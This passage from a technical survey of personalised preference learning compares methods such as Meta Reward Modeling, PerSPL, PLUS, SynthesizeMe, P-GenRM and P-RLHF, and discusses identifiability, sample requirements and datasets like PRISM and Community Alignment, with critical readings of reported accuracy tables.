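Barreto and colleagues give another bound for the model that training selects. It replaces g with ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of meaningfully different models that training could select, and adds a small term for the differences this count ignores. If every person has separate weights, each new person multiplies N, so ln N grows in proportion to the number of people and cancels the benefit of adding more people. Barreto and colleagues avoid this by treating the fitting of weights as part of the model, which then takes a few of a user's answers as input, so each person must provide several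 answers.

*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many comparisons each user must answer when some of what has to be learned is common to all users. It assumes that each user has an ideal point in a space with d dimensions, and that all users share one measure of distance, which has D = d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers. In an idealised setting where each answer reveals exactly how much closer one item is than another, K users must supply at least d + D/K answers each on average. With ten dimensions, a lone user needs 65 answers, eleven users need 15 each, and a thousand users need just over ten each. Adding users reduces each person's share of the answers needed to learn the distance measure almost to zero, but no user can give fewer than ten answers. Real users would need to give more, because their answers are noisy and reveal only which item is closer.

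The table shows the trade-off for a budget of 1,000 comparisons, with both variances again at 0.05. The last column gives the total number of pairs of answers from the same person.

| People | Comparisons each | Bound | Same-person pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.036 | 500 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.077 | 4,500 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.212 | 24,500 |

Going from one comparison to two costs little by the bound's standard, and it is the step that makes individual differences visible at all.

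### Divided or undecided?

Suppose fifty people choose a brief answer over a detailed one 90% of the time, another fifty do so 10% of the time, and each person chooses once. The brief answer would win about half the comparisons, just as it would if all hundred people had no preference and chose at random. Personalisation would greatly help the divided population and do nothing for the one without preferences, but we can't tell the two populations apart from one comparison per person, however many people answer.

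Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish a divided population from an undecided one. If each person in the divided population gives their preferred answer 90% of the time, 82% of people would give the same answer twice (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% in the undecided population, where each person is equally likely to give either answer.

Asking about many different prompts doesn't help if each person answers only once and the two groups have exactly opposite tastes. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If half the users have weights β and half have −β, the two groups' probabilities of preferring the first response add up to 1 on every pair, so the average is always one half.

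The groups don't need to be equal in size. Let p be the probability that a member of the larger group prefers the first response. If sixty people have one taste and forty have the opposite taste, the average is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.2p + 0.8 × 0.5.

The right-hand side describes twenty people with the first taste and eighty who choose at random. The two populations give identical data on every possible pair, so a developer could mistake a large minority with strong views for people who don't care. Better training can't fix this. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that a set of comparisons that doesn't identify who made each one encodes only how often each response beats each other response to the same prompt.

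Chidambaram and colleagues claim in their abstract that pairwise comparisons are insufficient with any finite amount of data per user. Their proof covers only the case of one comparison per user, and in the example above, two answers per person were enough.

### Three options

One proposed solution is to let people choose among three responses. A theorem from econometrics shows that one such choice per person can reveal the full distribution of tastes in a population.

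If the example also had a medium-length answer, with a reward halfway between the other two, that answer's share of choices would distinguish the divided population from the undecided one. People who like brevity would choose the brief, medium and detailed answers in the ratio 9:3:1, and people who like detail would choose them in the ratio 1:3:9. The shares would then be 38%, 23% and 38% across the divided population, and 33% each in the undecided population.

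A population in which everybody slightly dislikes medium answers could also produce shares of 38%, 23% and 38%. But if offered only the brief and medium answers, those people would choose the brief one 62.5% of the time, whereas the divided population would split evenly. The theorem therefore requires responses whose features vary widely. It also assumes that people's tastes are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see.

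The theorem lets us recover the mix of tastes in the population, but not any one person's taste. Someone who picks the detailed answer has a 90% chance of belonging to the group that likes detail, whether they chose from two answers or three. A new user still has to answer questions, but knowing the population's mix makes each of their answers more useful.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice, picking whichever of two or three phrases best matched their personality. The training method alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. The table shows how well the models predicted choices between two phrases.

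| | Personality A | Opposite of A | Personality C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Types inferred from choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types inferred from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with both opposed personalities, but accuracy remained far below that of models trained with the types known. Those models also had more data, so the difficulty of inferring types doesn't explain the whole gap. Identifiability is a guarantee about unlimited data, and in practice one choice per person evidently provides limited information.

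### Repeated questions and an option to abstain

People may also have no preference but choose anyway because the interface requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate this from other kinds of disagreement. They code a choice of the first response as +1, a choice of the second as −1 and no preference as 0, and define three quantities for each question:

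- μ, the average answer;
- τ, the persistent disagreement, which is the variance between people of their own average answers;
- α, the share of answers that would be 0 if the interface allowed it.

They assume that people with no preference toss a fair coin when forced to choose. One forced choice per person then reveals only μ. If μ is 0, the population could consist of people who have preferences but choose erratically (τ = 0, α = 0), of two opposed camps (τ = 1, α = 0), or of people with no preference (τ = 0, α = 1). A developer should average out the noise in the first population, personalise for the second, and ask the third for more information.

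Researchers can measure τ by asking the same person the same question twice. It equals the covariance of the two answers, which is also twice the difference between how often two random people disagree and how often one person changes their answer. With the sixty people who usually choose the brief answer and the forty who usually choose the detailed one, two random people disagree 48.7% of the time and one person changes their answer 18% of the time, so τ is 0.61. If all hundred people chose the brief answer 58% of the time, both rates would be 48.7% and τ would be 0. Dong and colleagues lacked this measurement for the Reddit summaries, so they couldn't tell how much of the annotators' disagreement was noise.

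Asking someone the same question repeatedly can't show whether they are erratic or indifferent, because either way their answers are unrelated to each other. Letting people abstain reveals α directly, but with one answer per person it can't separate noise from lasting disagreement between people. Saravanan and colleagues prove that identifying all three quantities requires both repeated questions and an option to abstain. They suggest repeating questions on only a subset of the data, which would keep the cost down.

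Their guarantees still require a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to choose the right response to disagreement on one question with 95% confidence, when τ and α are each at least 0.13 from the thresholds that determine the choice. The formula requires about 9,100 repeated pairs, 36,000 ordinary comparisons and 570 answers with an option to abstain. These are worst-case figures, but in simulations the method worked reliably with 512 ordinary comparisons and at most 64 each of the other two kinds. All the tests used synthetic data.

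The method also assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their tastes. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make persistent disagreement look larger than it is. Even a correct estimate of τ doesn't show that people have different values, because some may consistently interpret the question differently.

Linking answers to people is useful even if the goal is a single policy for everybody. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Pairing each comparison with another from the same person lets these methods approximately correct towards the policy with the highest average reward. If every type of user judges every item, an exact method exists, but it can learn only from items on which all types agree, and the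 paper proves that no exact method of this kind can use the rest. Shirali and colleagues conclude that using all the data efficiently requires training individual reward models, despite the extra training involved.

### When people write their own prompts

PRISM has several comparisons from each person, but its participants wrote their own prompts, so differences in taste are hard to separate from differences in topic. Suppose one participant asks about tax returns and chooses detailed answers, while another asks about a bereavement and chooses brief ones. They may have different tastes, or they may both prefer detailed answers about tax and brief ones about bereavement. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but they predict opposite choices if the first participant later asks about a bereavement.

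The problem is especially clear for methods that use a shared reward basis. In PReF's table of users and response pairs, a pair that only one person has judged has a single entry. Almost any user weights can reproduce that entry if the reward gaps are chosen to fit, so it gives no information about the weights. The link between different people's choices comes from the network's assumption that similar texts have similar basis rewards, and the results depend heavily on how well that assumption holds.

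Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem ill-posed unless different users judge some of the same comparisons. To create this overlap on PRISM, they used GPT-4o to simulate 50 users' preferences for each prompt, but they name a large dataset with overlapping human judgements as an important goal for future work.

### Community Alignment

A few months later, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released such a dataset, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India each repeatedly picked the best of four responses. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote the others and all the later messages.

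| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People who judged each prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

The shared prompts account for at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the total. Researchers can observe disagreement directly on these prompts, while the other prompts cover more of what people ask. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which could help distinguish differences in taste from different readings of the prompt.

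Shared prompts reveal little if the responses are too similar, and Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots' responses usually are. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, participants chose among responses that reflected different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all the models gave responses that favoured secular over traditional values, and self-expression over economic and physical security. When a model generated four responses independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

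The lack of variety also limits what a model can learn from PRISM. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel its comparisons, always choosing the response closer to a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on these labels beat the original models on that value only about as often as chance would predict. When they replaced PRISM's responses with deliberately varied ones, the win rates rose to 70–90%. The experiment shows what models can learn from the responses but doesn't measure what people want, because GPT-4o both chose the labels and judged the results.

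In Community Alignment, three of the four opening responses come from a request for variety, and the fourth is a model's ordinary answer. People may therefore disagree more about these responses than about a chatbot's usual ones, which makes the lack of any benefit in the 200-person test more surprising. At the variances assumed earlier, Barreto and colleagues' bound is 0.050 for 200 people with 225 pairs each. It would fall to 0.011 with all 3,603 people and 67 comparisons each, and this larger test would need no new data.

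## Meta Reward Modeling and written profiles: adapting to a new user

A new user provides only a few answers, however many people contributed to the training data. LoRe and PReF fit a reward basis to the users in that data, on the assumption that it will also suit new users. Meta-learning directly trains the model to adapt to new users. It repeatedly treats a user from the training data as new, adapts the model to a few of their preference pairs, and then updates the model so that the same adaptation would have worked better.

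### Practising on seen users

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which Cai and colleagues published in January 2026, applies model-agnostic meta-learning, a general method from 2017. Like LoRe, MRM scores a response using a weighted combination of basis rewards. All users share the same basis rewards, only two in the main experiments, and the same starting weights, w₀. MRM then adapts only the weights to each user.

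Training divides each seen user's pairs into a support set, with 10% of them, and a query set with the rest. The inner update starts from w₀ and takes one step towards fitting the support set:

w_user = w₀ − α ∇L_support(w₀),

where L is the Bradley–Terry loss, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α is the step size. Take the basis with one reward for detail and one for warmth, starting weights of (0.5, 0.5) and a step size of 0.5. The user's only support pair is a choice of answer A, which leads by 2 on detail and trails by 1 on warmth. The model gave this choice a 62% chance. The inner update changes the weights to about (0.88, 0.31), which raises the chance to 81%.

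The outer update then checks the new weights on the query set. Suppose the user also chose an answer that leads by 1 on detail and trails by 1 on warmth. The starting weights gave that choice a 50% chance, and the adapted weights give it 64%. Training changes both w₀ and the basis to raise this second figure. Since w_user depends on w₀, the chain rule gives

gradient for w₀ = (I − α ∇²L_support(w₀)) ∇L_query(w_user),

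where I is the identity matrix and ∇² stands for second derivatives. The bracket accounts for the fact that a different starting point would have led to a different inner update. LoRe looks for a basis that fits the seen users well once their weights are fully trained, whereas MRM looks for one that works after a single step.

Some users remain badly predicted after the inner update, and MRM gives them more influence on the outer one. It multiplies each user's query loss by

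σ((loss − τ)/γ),

where τ is a threshold and γ controls how sharply the weighting changes around it. Cai and colleagues set τ at the median loss of the users in the current batch and γ at 0.5. Their batches contain only two users, so if the losses are 0.9 and 0.5, the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40. This helps people with unusual tastes, but it also helps people who choose carelessly, because both have high losses.

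When a new user arrives, the program runs the inner update on all the pairs they have supplied and stores the resulting weights, leaving the basis fixed.

### The test on PRISM and TL;DR

Cai and colleagues used 1,287 PRISM participants, with an average of six dialogues each, and 40 labellers of Reddit summaries. Half the people in each dataset were unseen users. They split each person's data equally between training (or adaptation, for unseen users) and testing, but used only 100 or 150 training pairs from each seen labeller and 50 adaptation pairs from each unseen one. They ran the experiment 20 times with different divisions into seen and unseen users. The table gives the average accuracy per user, with 100 training pairs per seen labeller. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) and SynthesizeMe are described below.

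| | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Pooled | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.7% | 61.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.3% | 64.5% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
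| MRM | 64.8% | 64.9% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| MRM, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.6% |

With 150 pairs per seen labeller, MRM correctly predicted 69.5% of unseen labellers' choices and the pooled model 68.2%. Cai and colleagues highlight improvements of 1.1% to 2.1% over the best rival, but these come from the bottom row of the table, where MRM has the advantage of newer embeddings. In the rows with older embeddings, MRM leads the best rival by 0.2 to 0.5 points and the pooled model by 0.5 to 1.2.

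Personalisation may explain little of even this small lead. Cai and colleagues found that MRM was only slightly less accurate with one basis reward than with two, and that adding more made no noticeable difference. But with one basis reward, a user's single weight can only scale the rewards. Unless the weight is negative, every user gets the same ranking of responses, so most of MRM's accuracy can't depend on telling users apart. The inner update is also just one step of Adam, a standard training algorithm whose first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.001 on PRISM. Unless the basis rewards are very large, such a small change would hardly affect anyone's ranking. But accuracy for unseen users rose as they supplied more pairs, so the adaptation must have had some effect.

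Cai and colleagues also compared the methods on the users each one served worst. MRM did better than the others on the worst-served 10%, 20% and 50%. The table shows figures for unseen PRISM participants, with the older embeddings. The bottom row is a calculation for comparison, which assumes that everyone has ten test pairs and that the model has a 65% chance of being right about each pair.

| | Everyone | Worst 50% | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
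|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM | 64.9% | 53.2% | 43.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra weight for hard users | 64.5% | 52.7% | 43.5% | 37.2% |
| Without meta-learning | 63.1% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 36.1% |
| Luck alone | 65.0% | 52.8% | 43.7% | 37.4% |

An accuracy of 38% is below the 50% expected from guessing, but luck alone produces almost the same figures, because with so few test pairs a model will score badly on some users by chance. Ten test pairs per person is realistic, since the median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons and half of them went into the test. The worst-served users may therefore be mostly unlucky, rather than people with tastes the model can't represent. SynthesizeMe did worst on this measure, but Cai and colleagues tested it on only a quarter of each person's test pairs to save time. With three pairs each, luck alone would put the worst tenth at 19%.

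### Giving the model the user's pairs

A model can adapt to a new user without changing any weights. GPO, which Zhao, Dang and Grover introduced in 2023, adds a small transformer to a language model. The transformer takes embeddings of a group's earlier judgements, together with a new response, and predicts how the group would judge it. It learns to do this by predicting some of a group's judgements from others. After training, its weights stay fixed, and only the input changes for a new group or person. VPL also uses a new user's preference pairs without further training, but it compresses them into a latent variable before processing the response, whereas GPO can give more attention to the earlier judgements most relevant to that response.

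Few-Shot Preference Optimization (FSPO), which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to the policy. The chatbot receives a user's pairs as input and trains on many users, so it learns to adjust its answers to whatever pairs it receives. FSPO uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model also writes a description of the user as an intermediate step. Much of the training data is synthetic, and according to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Singh and colleagues showed that training on it helps the model generalise to real people.

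This kind of adaptation is immediate, but the input grows with every pair, and a model may be influenced more by the topics of the earlier conversations than by what they reveal about the user. In Cai and colleagues' test, GPO scored within 0.2 points of the pooled model.

### Learning from responses nobody has judged

Collecting judgements from a new user is slow, but generating more responses is easy. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements each user's few judged pairs with a large pool of single, unjudged responses. The program estimates which of these responses each user would like and trains on those estimates.

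That requires judging a response on its own, which an ordinary reward model can't do reliably. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model scores two answers about tax at 6 and 5, and two answers about bereavement at 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any cut-off that accepts the better answer about bereavement also accepts the worse answer about tax.

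PerSPL therefore adds a penalty for each labelled pair,

0.01 × ((r_chosen + r_rejected) / 2)²,

which is zero when the two scores average zero. Both pairs in the example would then move towards 0.5 and −0.5, and a cut-off at zero would separate the better answers from the worse ones.

For each user, the program next fits a rising step function that converts a score into the probability that the user chose a response with that score. An unjudged response counts as liked if its probability is above a threshold, set between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the dataset, and as disliked if its probability is below one minus that threshold. The program ignores responses in between. The same response can count as liked for one user and disliked for another. The program then trains a new reward model on the labelled pairs and these estimates, and repeats the cycle.

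A drawback of centring is that it treats every prompt as if it had one good answer and one bad one. When a user has to choose between two excellent answers, the rejected answer gets a negative score and helps to define what the user dislikes. The unjudged responses add no new evidence about the user's taste and can only help the model apply existing evidence to a wider range of text.

Xu and colleagues report that PerSPL had the highest average accuracy on all four of their datasets, for both seen and unseen users. The datasets include the Reddit summaries, with 100 pairs per seen labeller, and HelpSteer2, where each simulated user puts different weights on human ratings of five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity.

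| | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen | HelpSteer2, seen | HelpSteer2, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 64.5% | 64.6% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| Pooled | 63.2% | 64.3% | 63.0% | 63.2% |
| LoRe | 65.3% | 68.4% | 69.6% | 70.1% |
| MRM | 70.0% | 69.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| PerSPL, labelled pairs only | 69.5% | 69.7% | 70.9% | 71.1% |
| PerSPL without centring | 63.7% | 68.6% | 66.5% | 69.7% |
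| PerSPL | 70.7% | 70.1% | 71.6% | 71.2% |

Centring is clearly necessary, since the unjudged responses lower accuracy without it. With centring, they add about a point of accuracy for seen users but only 0.4 and 0.1 points for unseen ones. How carefully each team trains its models seems to matter more. When trained on labelled pairs alone, PerSPL uses the same reward formula as LoRe but is four points more accurate for seen labellers. The pooled model was probably badly trained, since it did worse than the existing reward model whose embeddings it used. In Cai and colleagues' test, a pooled model reached 67.8% on the same kind of data.

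An experiment with deliberately reversed labels supports the same conclusion. PerSPL's lead over MRM on HelpSteer2 grew as more labels were reversed, reaching 6.7 points when half were reversed. At that level the labels are random, so the lead can't come from learning anything about the users.

The largest gain on real people's choices was on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and pick the better answer. With 12 labelled pairs from each unseen user, PerSPL correctly predicted 81.0% of choices, LoRe 78.4% and MRM 77.2%. Only 38 people took part, 19 of them unseen. Xu and colleagues' confidence intervals reflect variation between five training runs, but not the larger variation that would come from sampling a different 38 people.

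### Summaries trained to be useful

A written description of a user can serve the same purpose as a vector of weights, and the user can read it. In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), which trains two language models together, one to write a summary of each user and the other to score responses using that summary.

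In each round, the summariser reads some of a user's earlier conversations and writes a summary z. The reward model then scores a chosen and a rejected response from the same user, with z in its prompt. The summariser's own reward is

log σ(r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z)),

so reinforcement learning favours summaries that make the user's other choices easier to predict. The reward model meanwhile trains on the latest summaries with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

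The first two columns below show accuracy on UltraFeedback-P with two and four types of simulated user. The last column shows accuracy on a new version of the Pets test, where the models trained on users who preferred either cats or dogs and were tested on users who preferred either birds or rabbits. All the reward models in the table are built on small language models.

| | Two types | Four types | New animals |
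|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 58.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| VPL | 58.4% | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| User's earlier choices in the prompt | 59.6% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| Summaries without training | 59.9% | 56.9% | 85.8% |
| PLUS | 69.4% | 62.1% | 93.7% |
| User's type in the prompt | 69.1% | 70.6% | 100% |

The bottom row shows the ceiling, which Kim and Kim's test of SPL lacked. With two types of user, PLUS reached it, so the summaries must have contained everything the reward model needed. With four types, PLUS closed about half the gap between the pooled model and the ceiling.

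Most of the improvement here came from training the summariser. Summaries from GPT-4o, a far larger model, gave an accuracy of only 59.3% with two types and 60.8% with four, even with a larger reward model. Untrained summarisers tended to describe the topics of the conversations or pick out accidental features, for example reporting that a user who liked cats preferred short factual statements. PLUS still reached 68.3% with two types when it received ordinary conversations with no rejected responses, so new users would not have to answer comparison questions.

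The test with new animals shows an advantage of written summaries. VPL's latent was trained only to separate cat lovers from dog lovers, so it had no way to represent a liking for birds. A summary can mention birds, and a pretrained language model has already learned what the word means. Untrained summaries gave 86%. Training raised that to 94%, but the increase is uncertain because there were only three runs and each figure has a margin of about ten points.

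Real people were much harder to predict. Nam and colleagues trained the models on 1,000 PRISM participants and tested them on held-out conversations. For participants seen in training, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices, VPL 60.4% and the pooled model 59.8%. For unseen participants, the researchers report that VPL, PLUS and the version with earlier choices in the prompt all performed poorly.

They also gave the summaries of 308 unseen participants to GPT-4o, which then answered two new prompts for each person. The personalised answers beat ordinary ones 72% of the time. The judge was a reward model given the participants' survey responses, so the result shows that the summaries moved GPT-4o's answers towards what people had asked for in the survey, but not that people would have chosen those answers.

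### Profiles without training: SynthesizeMe

SynthesizeMe writes its profiles by prompting a language model, without changing the model's weights. It works in three steps.

1. The model sees some of the user's pairs, guesses which response the user chose, and explains why. The program discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It repeats this ten times with different selections of pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
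2. The model turns those explanations into a persona, a short description of what the user wants.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the program searches in the same way for the most informative of the user's pairs and adds them as examples.

A developer can give the finished prompt to a language model acting as a judge or use it in training a reward model. One model can write the prompts and another can use them. Even prompts written by a model with 3 billion parameters helped GPT-4o mini predict choices.

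The method's designers tested it on PersonalRewardBench, which they built from the data of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. They kept only prompts that left room for personal taste and response pairs on which five AI judges often disagreed. Half the people appear only in the test set.

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as the judge, SynthesizeMe raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. The persona contributed little to these gains. On its own it gave about 54% on both datasets, while the example pairs on their own gave 62.0% and 57.8%. But with an 8-billion-parameter model and better instructions for writing personas, the persona alone raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2%.

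PRISM's participants had described in a sentence or two what they most wanted from an AI model, and GPT-4o mini compared the personas with these statements. It found a strong match for 56% of the personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model, but also for 46–47% of personas paired with a randomly chosen participant. Most of the personas' content therefore seems to apply to almost anyone. The personas fell into groups with names such as "Analytical Depth" and "Clear and Concise", which many chatbot users would accept as descriptions of themselves.

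### P-GenRM and its prototypes

SynthesizeMe gives each user one fixed persona, but the same person may want brevity while driving and detail at home. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), built on Llama 3.1 at Alibaba, writes a new persona for every prompt. Given the prompt, three of the user's earlier choices and the candidate responses, the model writes a persona suited to the situation, a list of weighted criteria, and a score for each response. For one PRISM participant, it gave specific, usable help a weight of 30 when the question was about music. When the question was about moral responsibility, it added a criterion for openness to several viewpoints.

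Training has three stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate only those evaluations by OpenAI's o3 that correctly predict the user's choice. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards the model for scoring the chosen response higher and, with half as much weight, for covering preferences that the user has stated or another model has inferred. The third stage uses increasingly difficult pairs and rewards only correct predictions.

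P-GenRM also uses the histories of similar users. It converts its descriptions of user preferences into embeddings and groups them around 50 prototypes. It then adjusts the prototypes so that, combined with a user's history, they help predict which response the user chose. For a new user, P-GenRM finds the nearest prototype and selects the most similar users in that group. It scores each response several times using the new user's history and several times using the similar users' histories, then adds the two averages to get the final score.

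| 8-billion-parameter models on PersonalRewardBench | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 evaluations from own history | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| P-GenRM, 32 from own history | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 from own history and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
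| P-GenRM, 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Most of the benefit from extra evaluations comes from averaging out the model's inconsistency. Thirty-two evaluations from the user's own history do almost as well as 16 plus eight from similar users, and evaluations from similar users alone do worse than the pooled model. Using 16 of each lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%, so other people's tastes are a poor substitute even when the program chooses similar users.

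Accuracy depends heavily on how many earlier choices are available from the user. On Chatbot Arena, it was 60% with one choice, 65% with two, and 73% with either three or four. Zhang and colleagues argue that three is the minimum for a consistent pattern. The eight-point jump from two choices to three is still hard to explain, since one more choice usually changes the evidence only slightly.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a chatbot with these rewards. Three AI judges rated how well its answers suited each user on a scale from 1 to 5. The 8-billion-parameter chatbot averaged 2.95 before reinforcement learning and 3.35 after it. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 3.16 without this training.

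### Words compared with vectors

On these benchmarks, written profiles are more accurate than vectors. P-GenRM leads VPL by about 15 points on Chatbot Arena and seven on PRISM, and PLUS leads it by 11 points with two types of simulated user. But VPL also trails the pooled model on PersonalRewardBench by wide margins, and the format of its user representation can't explain most of that deficit. A pooled model can learn from everyone, including the many Chatbot Arena visitors who judged only one or two pairs, whereas VPL needs several pairs from each person. In Cai and colleagues' test, where the methods had more similar data and embeddings, VPL and SynthesizeMe scored within about half a point of each other.

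P-GenRM's other advantage is that it reasons in writing before it gives a score. With P-GenRM's instructions but no further training, o3 reached 69.1% on Chatbot Arena and 63.9% on PRISM. Some of P-GenRM's lead over vector methods therefore comes from using a language model to evaluate the responses, and would remain even if the profile were less accurate.

Readability is a clearer benefit. Nam and colleagues suggest letting people read their summaries and edit or delete parts, which would be impossible with 512 unlabelled numbers. But a readable summary can still be wrong. PLUS rewards its summariser for improving the reward model's predictions, not for accuracy, so training could preserve a false statement about the user if it improved those predictions. With SynthesizeMe, editing the persona might have little effect, because much of the method's accuracy comes from the example pairs.

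P-GenRM needs much more computing time than VPL or MRM. VPL's encoder takes a fraction of a millisecond per user, and MRM performs one small update and stores two numbers. P-GenRM took 14 minutes on eight data-centre GPUs to evaluate the Chatbot Arena test set, and 23 minutes with 24 evaluations per prompt. PersonalRewardBench contains 1,338 Chatbot Arena pairs in total, so even the shorter run took more than 0.6 seconds per pair on all eight GPUs. That may be acceptable for choosing between a few answers, but training a policy can require millions of scores. PLUS needs less computation than P-GenRM because it writes one short summary per user and reuses it.

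### New users from the same source

In Cai and colleagues' test, every method was about as accurate for unseen users as for seen ones. This included the pooled model, which scored 64.3% and 64.2% on PRISM without adapting to individuals at all, so similar accuracy for both groups isn't evidence of successful adaptation. Cai and colleagues read the small gap as a sign that existing methods extract little information about each person.

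The unseen users in these tests are also more like the seen users than a product's future users would be. PRISM's participants all joined the same study, used the same interface and judged answers from the same pool of models. The same researchers trained all 40 labellers of Reddit summaries. Repeating the experiment with 20 random splits of those 40 people shows how much the result depends on the split, but not whether it would hold for other labellers.

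A few experiments go further. PReF was trained on simulated users and tested with 28 human volunteers, though the study could not separate the effect of personalisation from that of a generally more appealing style. PLUS was trained on cat and dog lovers and tested on bird and rabbit lovers, whose tastes were new to it, but these were simulated users who each cared about only one thing. When Xu and colleagues drew PerSPL's unjudged responses from language models absent from the labelled data, its advantage over training on labelled pairs alone shrank from 3.2 points to 0.7. That experiment changed the responses but not the kind of user.

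SynthesizeMe tuned its instructions for writing personas on one group of real people, in PRISM, and then used them for another, visitors who had brought their own questions to Chatbot Arena. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the full method predicted 61.6% of the visitors' choices, compared with 53.7% without personalisation. Only the instructions had to transfer, because each visitor still supplied their own pairs. Those pairs may have taught the judge what people in general prefer. Stronger judges gained less. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, fell from 68.1% to 66.4% with SynthesizeMe, possibly because the model had already trained on Chatbot Arena's public data.

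Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on a new task as well as new users. They trained it on PersonalRewardBench and applied it to LaMP-QA, a collection of questions from the Stack Exchange websites, with three past interactions for each user. Six language models answered the questions, and the researchers ranked them by P-GenRM's scores. Three language models, two of which were among the six, produced the reference ranking, using criteria drawn from each asker's own account of what they needed. The average rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.638 for P-GenRM and 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model not trained for personalisation.

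With six models to rank, the smallest step in this correlation is 2/35, or 0.057. One such step in one of the test's three subject areas changes the average by 0.019, which is P-GenRM's entire lead. The test also compares one ranking of the six models per subject area, not a separate ranking for each user. A pooled reward model that correctly ranked the six by average answer quality could therefore get a perfect score.

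## P-RLHF and PRISM-X: learned user vectors tested on the users themselves

Most of the evidence so far comes from predicting choices that people or simulated users had already made. A more direct test is to train a chatbot on people's choices and then have the same people talk to it. Kirk and colleagues did this in PRISM-X (May 2026) by inviting PRISM's participants back two years after the original study. Their chatbot used personalised RLHF (P-RLHF), which Li, Lipton and Leqi had introduced in February 2024 and evaluated only with simulated users.

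### A learned prefix for each user

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector of numbers. P-RLHF precedes the prompt with a few extra vectors that depend on the user and don't stand for any words. Training adjusts these vectors together with the model's own weights until the model's answers fit that user's recorded choices. In PRISM-X, each participant had ten of these vectors, which together make up the user vector.

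The most straightforward design gives every user a generic vector plus a personal offset. The model in PRISM-X has token vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so this design would have to learn 40,960 numbers per person from a median of 19 comparisons. Kirk and colleagues used a shared bank instead:

e_user = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀V₁₀,

where V₁ to V₁₀ are learned prefixes common to all users and w₁ to w₁₀ are the user's own weights. Each person then needs only ten numbers. LoRe and PReF also learn a short list of weights per user, but they mix finished rewards, whereas P-RLHF mixes the input to the language model. The network can respond to that mixture in complicated ways. This is more flexible than a reward basis, but fitting the weights is no longer a simple logistic regression.

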